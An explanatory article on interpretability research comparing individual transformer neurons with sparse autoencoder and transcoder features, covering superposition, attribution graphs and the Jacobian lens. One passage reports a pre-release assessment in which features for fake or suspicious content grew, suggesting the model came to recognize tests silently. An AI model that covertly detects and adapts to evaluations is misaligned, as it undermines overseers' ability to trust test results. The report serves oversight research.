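# The November 2026 Case for Studying Individual Neurons and the Sparse Autoencoder Program

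## Neurons, features and learned dictionaries

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by how its parts work. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, researchers split the numbers the model computes between reading a prompt and choosing the next word into units that a person can describe one at a time. They disagree about which units to use. A model's built-in units are its neurons, but in the early 2020s most researchers switched to "learned dictionaries", sets of units that a second network learns from the model's internal activity. In November 2026, Jasmine Shone of the Anthropic Fellows Program and Lisa Dunlap of the AI company Anthropic argued for returning to neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) answers three standing objections to neurons, and its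 companion post, *Part 2*, tries neurons out on safety tasks.

### The residual stream and the MLP layer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token position. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that much of this research uses, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP part (for "multilayer perceptron", also called the feed-forward layer), which works on each position by itself. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as

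$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $r^{(i)}$ is the vector after layer $i$, $a^{(i)}$ is the attention output and $m^{(i)}$ is the MLP output. The running sum is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier parts have added, so a researcher can ask how much any one part put in. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

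Inside the MLP layer, the model expands the vector into a longer list of numbers (14,336 of them in Llama-3.1-8B) and then multiplies that list by a matrix, the down projection, which brings it back to 4,096. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, and the number it holds is the neuron's activation. Multiplying a list by a matrix amounts to adding up the matrix's columns, each scaled by one entry of the list:

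$$m = \sum_j h_j\, w_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, and $w_j$ is its output vector, which is its column of the down projection. Training fixes $w_j$, so the input text changes only $h_j$. Steering is a standard technique that changes what a model does by adding a chosen vector to the residual stream, which is why Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) had already described neurons this way in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treating a neuron's input weights as a key that matches some pattern in the text and its output vector as a value that makes certain next tokens more likely.

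### The gate and the two poles of a neuron

In early transformers a neuron's activation depended on a single reading of the residual stream. Most recent open models use a gated version instead. In its common form, SwiGLU, the activation is

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x) \times (w_{\text{up}} \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = g\,\sigma(g)$$

where $x$ is a normalized copy of the residual stream and $\sigma$ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The two dot products measure how far $x$ points along the neuron's gate vector and along its up vector. When the gate reading $g$ is large and positive, $\sigma(g)$ is close to 1 and SiLU passes $g$ through almost unchanged: the gate is open. When $g$ is strongly negative, SiLU returns almost nothing. (Google's Gemma models use GeGLU, which swaps SiLU for a function of much the same shape.)

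Some small numbers show what follows from this.

| Gate reading | SiLU of it | Up reading | Activation | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.93 | 3 | 11.8 | 11.8 *w* |
| 4 | 3.93 | −3 | −11.8 | −11.8 *w* |
| −1 | −0.27 | 3 | −0.81 | −0.81 *w* |
| −1 | −0.27 | −3 | 0.81 | 0.81 *w* |
| −4 | −0.07 | 3 | −0.22 | −0.22 *w* |

In the first two rows, the gate is equally open and the activation is equally strong, but the neuron pushes the residual stream in opposite directions. The up reading can be negative, and it alone decides the sign once the gate is open. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, conclude that one gated neuron can add its output vector in some contexts and subtract it in others. Each sign of the activation is called a pole, a term that *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai,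 2026) also uses. A neuron's two poles can respond to quite different texts, so anyone who looks only at the passages with the highest positive activation sees at most half of the neuron's behavior.

Shone and Dunlap give the example of neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which promotes the token "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice it adds $-w$. Its positive activations belong to the fourth row of the table, where two negative readings multiply to a positive number.

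Which pole of a neuron counts as "positive" is an accident of training. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of a neuron's up vector and output vector together leaves every output of the model unchanged. Doubling the up vector and halving the output vector also changes nothing except the recorded activation, so comparing raw activations between neurons can mislead. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) handles this in one version of its method by scaling every output vector to length one and multiplying the activation by the vector's original length.

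A neuron with a negative gate reading can still matter, although SiLU never goes below about −0.28 and the neuron therefore adds little unless its up reading is large. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) describes an experiment that reversed the sign of these small negative SiLU values in selected neurons. With 2 percent of neurons altered, this damaged the model more than setting the positive values to zero did. Large positive gate values also matter, at least once a model has learned to use them. In *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), suppressing these values in small trained models made the models worse, but models trained from the start with a gate that closes again at high readings came within about 0.1 percent of ordinary ones.

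### Why neurons have natural axes and the residual stream does not

A vector space has no built-in axes, and a choice of axes is called a basis. Asking what a single coordinate means makes sense only if the model's computation singles that coordinate out. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a thought experiment. If a model handles a vector only through matrix multiplications, we can rotate the vector and build the reverse rotation into the weights that come next. The model still computes the same outputs, but every coordinate now has different content. This roughly describes the residual stream, since layers read it with matrices and add to it, so there is no reason in theory to expect its 1,000th entry to mean anything.

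The same trick fails in the MLP's hidden layer, because the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately. For example, ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ, so the axes are part of the computation. Interpretability researchers call this a privileged basis. A gated layer also has one, because SiLU and the multiplication both work entry by entry. The down projection then mixes the neurons into a vector for the residual stream, and the MLP layer's output has no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues suspect this is why their method works much better on neuron activations than on the layer's output.

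In trained models, the residual stream's coordinates are not quite as arbitrary as the theory implies. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally attributes this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the updates to each coordinate separately. The paper rules out the other two suspected causes, layer normalization and rounding error.

A privileged basis favors aligning a model's concepts with individual neurons but does not guarantee it. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), single neurons predicted properties of the text better than random combinations of neurons did, which is some evidence that the basis has this effect.

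### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a direction or unit taken to represent one concept that the model uses. Nobody has a satisfactory formal definition. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, but then "cat plus car" would qualify as well as "cat". They also considered limiting features to properties that people understand, but this would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding model had learned before chemists discovered it. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, still lists the nature of features among the field's most significant open questions.

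Most work assumes that each feature has a direction, and that an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by that feature's strength. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues regard its weak form, that some concepts are represented this way, as well supported. The strong form, that all concepts are represented this way, is false for some models.

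A neuron is polysemantic if it fires on several seemingly unrelated inputs. The term describes how the neuron's responses appear to an observer. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that the label can depend on what the observer counts as a single concept, and that responses that look unrelated may turn out to share a rule.

According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature also registers weakly on its neighbors. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, overlapping features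 are rarely active together and interference does little harm. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a tiny network given five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were dense, it stored the two most important and dropped the others. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in opposed pairs. At 90 percent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighboring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength registers at 0.31 on each neighbor, an error small enough for a nonlinear function to filter out.

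"Polysemantic" and "in superposition" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. Suppose that in a layer of two neurons, feature A adds (1, 1) to the activations and feature B adds (1, −1). The first neuron fires for both A and B, so it is polysemantic. But the features are not in superposition, because there are only two of them in two dimensions. Half the sum of the activations gives the exact amount of A, and half the difference gives the exact amount of B. The features are at an angle to the neurons, and a rotation would align them.

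If a third feature, C, contributes (1, 0), then activations of (1, 0) could come from C at full strength or from A and B at half strength each. No rotation can separate the three features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the feature directions are the columns of a matrix $W$, and the layer exhibits superposition if $W^TW$ has no inverse, which is always true when there are more features than dimensions. A preference for explanations with few active features can still resolve the ambiguity, and here it selects C.

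A count of polysemantic neurons does not establish superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* says that this would take evidence both that the model has more features than neurons and that the neuron basis is meaningful, so that the model would have aligned features with neurons if it had enough of them. For the first, the study cites the number of compound words and facts that models handle, which seems to far exceed their number of neurons.

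### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If superposition is real, the way to recover the features is to look for more directions than there are dimensions and to insist that only a few be active at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with a small network trained on a large sample of the model's activation vectors. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, an encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $z$, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from them:

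$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by $\lambda$, a penalty that drives most of them to zero. After training, the researcher keeps the dictionary, which has two parts for each feature: a row of the encoder that detects it and a column of the decoder that gives its direction.

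The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature activations. If a feature is present at strength 5, its direction has length one and $\lambda$ is 1, the loss is lowest when the activation is 4.5, because lowering it from 5 to 4.5 reduces the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with a TopK rule, which keeps the *k* largest feature activations, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty from the loss. They trained a TopK SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. A later variant, used in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens at once, so some tokens can have more active features than others, and replaces the limit with a fixed threshold after training.

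An SAE describes a vector at one point in the model. It gives no account of how an MLP layer turned one vector into the next. Following an SAE feature through the layer means going through a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the answer holds only for the input at hand. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, get round this by changing the training target. A transcoder takes the MLP layer's input $x$ and has to predict the layer's output:

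$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

A good transcoder can replace the layer it imitates, and its weights reveal facts about the model that hold for every input. The direct effect of one transcoder feature on another in a later layer is the first feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the second's encoder vector, and that dot product is the same for every input. Researchers can also compare a feature's encoder vector with each token's starting vector to infer what activates the feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", from which Dunefsky and colleagues inferred, without reading any example text, that it fires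 on mostly Polish surnames.

### How alike neurons and transcoder features are

The transcoder equations describe an MLP. Each transcoder feature reads one direction from the residual stream and writes one direction back, as a neuron does in an MLP without gates. A transcoder differs from the original layer in that it is wider and is trained to use few units at a time. Ye and colleagues call the transcoder the closest counterpart to the layer's own neurons.

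| | Gated neuron | SAE feature | Transcoder feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | MLP input, along a gate vector and an up vector | The vector it helps rebuild, along one encoder vector | MLP input, along one encoder vector |
| Activation | Either sign | Zero or positive | Zero or positive |
| Writes | Output vector | Decoder vector | Decoder vector |
| Training goal | Predicting the next token | Rebuilding a vector from few features | Matching the MLP output with few features |
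| Sum over all units | The MLP output, exactly | An approximation of the vector | An approximation of the MLP output |

The last row shows a real advantage of neurons. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, Ye and colleagues found that an SAE accounted for 70 percent of the variance in the vectors it rebuilt and a transcoder for 64 percent. The neurons account for all of it because they are the layer's own units.

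Gating also makes neurons harder to handle. A later neuron reads an earlier neuron's output with two vectors and multiplies the results, so no single fixed number describes the link between the two neurons, whereas one does for a pair of transcoder features. Researchers can still learn a good deal from the weights alone. Gerstner and Schütze compared each neuron's reading vectors with its output vector in 12 models. In the early-middle layers, neurons that add more of the direction they detect outnumber those that remove it, and in later layers the balance shifts towards removal.

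## The case for learned dictionaries

Many of the people who built the case for dictionaries started out studying neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. After thousands of hours, they believed the typical neuron could be understood. They found neurons that detect curves at a particular angle and others that detect a dog's head whichever way it faces. They could also work out from the weights how the network builds one detector from others. A car neuron, for example, combines detectors for windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

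### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons, however, respond to several unrelated things. Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these share some subtle visual quality, Olah and colleagues generated images that excite the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers and cat eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with nothing in common. Such neurons make the weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

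The car neuron offered a clue to where such neurons come from. One layer later the network does not build another pure car detector. It spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already told cars and dogs apart, so the mixing was not a failure to distinguish them. Olah and colleagues suggested that it saves neurons and does little harm so long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, and they named it superposition. (Cammarata later came to a different reading of this evidence.)

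Elhage and colleagues worked out when this trade pays. Their toy network has to compress a set of features and then rebuild them. Each extra feature that it represents lowers its error, and each overlap between features raises it. In a purely linear network the overlap is never worth accepting, so the network stores one feature per dimension and drops the rest. A ReLU changes that. In the smallest case, two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions:

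$$h = x_1 - x_2, \qquad \hat{x}_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h), \qquad \hat{x}_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$$

If only the first feature is present, at strength 0.8, the network reconstructs (0.8, 0) exactly, because the ReLU changes the second feature's value from −0.8 to 0. The network makes errors only when both features are present. For example, it reconstructs strengths of 0.8 and 0.5 as 0.3 and 0.

Whether sharing is better depends on how often that happens. Suppose each feature is present with probability *p*, at a strength drawn evenly from 0 to 1. Sharing then has an expected squared error of $p^2/3$. The alternative, storing one feature and always guessing the average value of the other, has an expected squared error of $p/3 - p^2/4$. For features present 90 percent of the time, the error is 0.27 with sharing and about 0.10 with the alternative. For features present 5 percent of the time, it is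 0.0008 with sharing and 0.016 with the alternative, almost twenty times as large.

Most concepts a language model needs are absent from most text. If the same arithmetic applies to real models, they should use superposition heavily, and many of their neurons should be polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues did not claim that much. Their data were synthetic, and they thought it very unclear which results would carry over to real networks.

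### Evidence from language models

Evidence from trained language models came in 2023. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* searched the Pythia models, a family of open research models, for neurons that detect compound words such as "social security", which mean something neither word means alone. Many neurons looked almost perfect on the test data but also fired for large numbers of unrelated phrases in a wider sample of text. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

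Three such neurons together did much better. Each fired for "social security" and for many other things, but those others differed from neuron to neuron, so summing the three activations separated "social security" almost completely from every other word pair in the data. A model could recover a feature from superposition this way, and the study presents this as the first example found in a real language model.

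The compound-word neurons came from early layers. In the middle layers, the same study found neurons that seemed to have a single meaning, including one that fires on French text and one that responds to the word "return" only in Go code. Ablating a single French neuron raised loss on French text by an average of 8 percent in the 70-million-parameter model and 0.2 percent in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The study therefore supports superposition in some layers but doesn't show that neurons are a poor unit of analysis everywhere.

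Researchers had also begun to doubt their readings of neurons. The usual method was to collect the passages on which a neuron fires most strongly and look for a common theme. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on BERT, an early language model from Google. Unit 221 of the last layer seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs among questions from the website Quora, historical events in Wikipedia sentences, and characters taking an object from a pocket or a case in sentences from novels. Across four collections of text, the units showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

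This is good evidence against trusting top examples from one collection, but weak evidence against studying neurons. The units were coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, not neurons in an MLP layer, so there is little theoretical reason to expect them to mean anything. Annotators agreed on a pattern in 80 percent of the sentence sets for these units, 82 percent of the sets for random directions, and 14 percent of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, which makes the extreme sentences along almost any direction resemble one another.

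The first attempt to explain every neuron in a sizable language model gave discouraging results. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the work with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron fired, wrote a short explanation, and used it to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. The explanation's score depended on how well these predictions matched the real activations. Of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, a little over 1,000, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. A follow-up, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), found high error rates even among the most confident explanations, and little evidence that the neurons played the causal role described.

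A low score can also come from a weak explainer. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and average scores rose when more capable models wrote the explanations. The method allowed only a short description of the text that activates a neuron, and ignored the neuron's effect on the output. Still, in 2023, people who wanted to understand whole models had a theory that predicted messy neurons and a survey that seemed to confirm it.

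### Towards Monosemanticity

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, made the most detailed comparison of that period between neurons and dictionary features. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and a 128-dimensional residual stream. The neurons were plain ReLUs without a separate gate, so their activations were never negative.

Bricken and colleagues first tried to avoid the problem by training models without superposition, in which only one neuron tended to fire at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose four contexts, A to D, are equally common, each has its own correct next token, and the model has a single on/off neuron. If the neuron fires only in A, the model is certain there and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both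 A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss drops to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training on next-token prediction therefore favors giving the neuron two meanings. Bricken and colleagues set out instead to decompose an ordinary model after training.

*Towards Monosemanticity* trained SAEs on 8 billion vectors of neuron activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and concentrated on one with 4,096. Each feature was a weighted combination of the model's 512 neurons. One feature fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98 percent of those on which it is strongly active. Forcing the feature to a high value made the model write Arabic script. No single neuron matches this feature. The neuron whose activity follows it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English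 languages. The feature gives sizable weight to 27 neurons. A dictionary trained on a second model, identical except for its random starting point, contained a feature whose activity correlated with this one at 0.91.

Bricken and colleagues had picked the Arabic feature because it was easy to test. To assess typical units, one of them, Adam Jermyn, rated 162 features and neurons on a five-part rubric without knowing which were which. For each unit, he saw examples from eleven evenly spaced bands between zero and its maximum activation, because many neurons look consistent near the top of their range but not lower down.

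| Rated by the annotator | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Fit with the tokens on which the unit fires strongly | 0–5 |
| Fit with the next tokens that the unit promotes | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens do not fit, whether the size of the effect sets them apart | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The highest possible total is 14, because full marks for the promoted tokens leave no misfits to rate. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature band scored 12. Features also did better in automated tests with Anthropic's Claude. Given an explanation of a unit, Claude had to judge whether the unit promotes a particular token. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

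The gap is wide, but it comes from one annotator, who was also an author, and one very small model. That model has only 512 neurons to cover all of its training text, so training strongly favors sharing neurons among concepts. A larger model has many more neurons but also many more concepts to store, so theory alone does not determine whether the gap widens or narrows with size.

To check whether the features reflected the model or merely the text, Bricken and colleagues also trained a dictionary on a copy of the model with its weights shuffled. This dictionary had many features for single tokens, but the team could make little sense of the others. In a separate test, they replaced the real neuron activations with the 4,096-feature dictionary's output, and the model kept 79 percent of the benefit it gets from its MLP layer. With a dictionary of 131,072 features, it kept 94.5 percent.

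Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and found that only 4 percent of the features could each be accounted for by a single neuron. Another 4 percent took two to ten neurons, and the remaining 92 percent were spread across many. If the features are what matter, a researcher who looks at neurons one at a time would miss most of them.

### Larger models

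Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reported similar findings in models with several layers in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a month before *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared. They applied SAEs mainly to the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and scored the features with the method of Bills and colleagues. SAE features scored higher than the stream's own coordinates, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, but the lead shrank with depth and almost vanished in the last layer. Because the main comparison was with coordinates of the residual stream, the study provides less evidence about neurons than the one-layer study does.

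Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether features isolate the cause of a behavior. They used sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should finish with "Bob". They then replaced Bob with another name, recorded the feature activations, and copied them one by one into the model's run on the original sentence. Copying a few SAE features shifted the model's answer towards the new name as much as copying a larger number of principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

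No one yet knew whether any of this would work on a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle of the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Larger dictionaries wasted more of their capacity. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 2 percent of the features in the smallest dictionary never fired, compared with 65 percent in the largest.

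The features were more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and on photographs of it, although the SAE saw only text during training. When Templeton and colleagues held this feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Other features respond to security flaws in code, to flattery, and to deception. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into these, since a model can represent lying without lying. They also looked for individual neurons that matched the features. For 82 percent of the features they sampled, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation with the feature above 0.3.

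The sparse autoencoder program's strongest argument, on its own terms, was that a standard method had found units that people could name, that changed the model's behavior when forced on, and that mostly matched no single neuron. It found such units first in a model with 512 neurons and then in a commercial model.

### Tracing a computation

A list of features does not explain how a model computes one feature from another. Transcoders made the connections between features easy to compute, because each connection is a fixed dot product.

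In a large dictionary, however, most of those dot products are not zero, because thousands of overlapping directions cannot all be at right angles. Many links therefore exist only as a by-product of superposition and play no useful part in the model's computation. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these links interference weights and gives them as the main reason Anthropic turned to attribution graphs. An attribution graph explains the model's behavior on a single prompt rather than in general. Only a small share of the features are active on any one prompt, so most of the spurious links drop out.

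Anthropic introduced the method in March 2025. Its researchers replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. They run a prompt, keep the original model's attention patterns, and add correction terms for the transcoder's errors. With these held fixed, the effect of one active feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the link between them. They discard the weak links and group features with similar meanings.

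Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas and for "state" activate a group of features for Texas. Features for "capital" activate a group that pushes the model to name a capital city. Both groups activate features that promote the word "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly, but more weakly. To test this account, the researchers replaced the Texas features in Haiku itself with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

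The experiment is evidence that the model works out the state on its way to the answer, which the output alone could not show. Graphs were not usually this clear, and the researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### What researchers use dictionaries for now

By 2026 the studies from before 2025 were mainly of historical interest. The models they examined were small or had long been retired, and methods for training dictionaries had improved. But dictionaries were still widely used, partly because outside researchers no longer had to train their own. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders for its open Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It covers every layer of each model, including the versions trained for conversation, so researchers can study behavior such as refusals.

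AI companies also use dictionaries to check models before release. For its September 2025 safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic took transcripts designed to elicit misbehavior and compared how active SAE features were on them early and late in the model's final phase of training. Features for fake or suspicious content were among those whose activity grew most, a sign that the model had become better at recognizing tests. Researchers could not easily have learned this from reading transcripts, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

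Features also serve as practical tools. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey from October 2026, cites work that uses SAEs to filter training data, retrieve documents, remove knowledge from a model and steer its refusals. On several practical tasks, simpler methods have done as well as SAEs or better.

### What the program claims

Anthropic announced its 2023 results in *Towards monosemanticity*, claiming to have found "better units of analysis than individual neurons". The more ambitious reading of this claim is that models are really made of features, and that a dictionary discovers them. Bricken and colleagues did not commit to this reading, although they took the matching features in separately trained models as a sign that features are more than a convenience. Their results also made it hard to say what the true set of features would be. The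 dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as plain text, the dictionary with 4,096 had three, and the dictionary with 16,384 had many more.

The modest reading only compares two descriptions of the same layer, and it can be tested. Bricken and colleagues listed what a useful decomposition needs: people can say when each unit is active, they can say what it does to the rest of the model, and the units together account for much of what the layer does. Turned into a comparison with neurons, the claim is that for a typical MLP layer in a current language model, a dictionary can be trained such that:

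- a short description of a unit predicts its activation on new text, over its whole range, better than a description of a neuron does;
- the same description better predicts what happens when someone ablates the unit or forces it on;
- explaining a given share of the model's behavior takes fewer dictionary units than neurons.

A fair test would use the same explainer for neurons and dictionary features, and would describe a gated neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The 2023 studies didn't need to do this for ReLU neurons, whose activations are never negative. The third condition must also count the part of the layer's output that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, since the neurons' activations determine the full output. Even if superposition is real, the claim could fail if training does not find the right features or if small groups of neurons describe the layer just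 as well.

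## The case Shone and Dunlap make for neurons

Earlier comparisons of neurons with dictionary features focused mainly on which texts make a unit fire. Shone and Dunlap also ask what the unit contributes when it fires. A neuron that fires on ten kinds of text adds the same output vector each time, varying only in sign and size, so its effect on the model can be simple even if those texts have little in common.

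Their first post names three objections that led researchers away from neurons, and answers each of them this way:

- *One neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs.* In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.
- *The representation of a concept can change from one layer to the next.* A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.
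- *Facts seem to lie scattered over many neurons.* They usually do, but the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still read it.

The answers build on one another. A neuron's output vector is fixed after training, so a researcher can translate it into words once, without looking at any input. If the translation is usually a single concept, it can serve as the neuron's label. If labels keep their meaning across layers, neurons from layer 10 and layer 25 can go in the same list. Without such labels, a list of the many neurons behind a fact would not be very informative. The companion post uses neurons picked by these labels to detect harmful text, steer models and look for hidden behavior. All of this depends on a trustworthy way of translating vectors into words.

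### The Jacobian lens

Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens takes a vector from the middle of a model and returns a ranked list of the words that the vector makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text.

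An older technique, the logit lens, skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final matrix directly to the intermediate vector. This works if every layer uses the same coordinates for the same concept, which is less and less true further from the output. The J-lens replaces the skipped layers with an estimate of their effect.

To build the estimate, Gurnee and colleagues start with one prompt, one layer $\ell$ and one token position $t$. A small nudge to the residual stream there changes the final residual stream at that position and at every later one. For a small enough nudge, the change is proportional to the nudge, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, gives the proportions. Gurnee and colleagues compute it by backpropagation, the procedure that also supplies gradients during training, but they leave the model's weights alone. They then average over starting positions, over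 the same and later positions $t'$, and over a thousand prompts that resemble pretraining text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The result is one square matrix per layer. To read a vector $h$ from layer $\ell$, they multiply it by $J_\ell$, normalize it as the model would, and multiply by the unembedding $W_U$, the final matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

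$$\text{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,h)\big)$$

Sorting the scores gives the word list.

The averaging over contexts matters most, because it lets the J-lens pick out directions that generally make a word more likely and drop those that happened to do so once. Suppose that adding direction *u* raises the score of "Paris" by 2 in every context, while adding direction *v* raises it by 4 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 4 in the other half. On a single prompt from the first half, *v* looks like the better "Paris" direction, but averaged over all contexts, the effect of *u* is 2 and the effect of *v* is 0.

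Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) compares the logit lens with the J-lens on Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, after which body parts such as "legs" and "claws" take over. The prompt never names the animal, so the J-lens shows an intermediate step toward the answer.

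Such a word list is only a hypothesis about what a vector does on a given prompt. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that a Jacobian describes small changes near the point where it is computed, and that this guarantee does not carry over to an average across prompts and positions. Researchers have to intervene to test the hypothesis. When Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's answer to a question about how many legs the animal has changed from 8 to 6. Swaps were less reliable in a wider test that included exchanging one country for another and asking for the capital, language or continent. The model gave the answer that matched the swap in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength.

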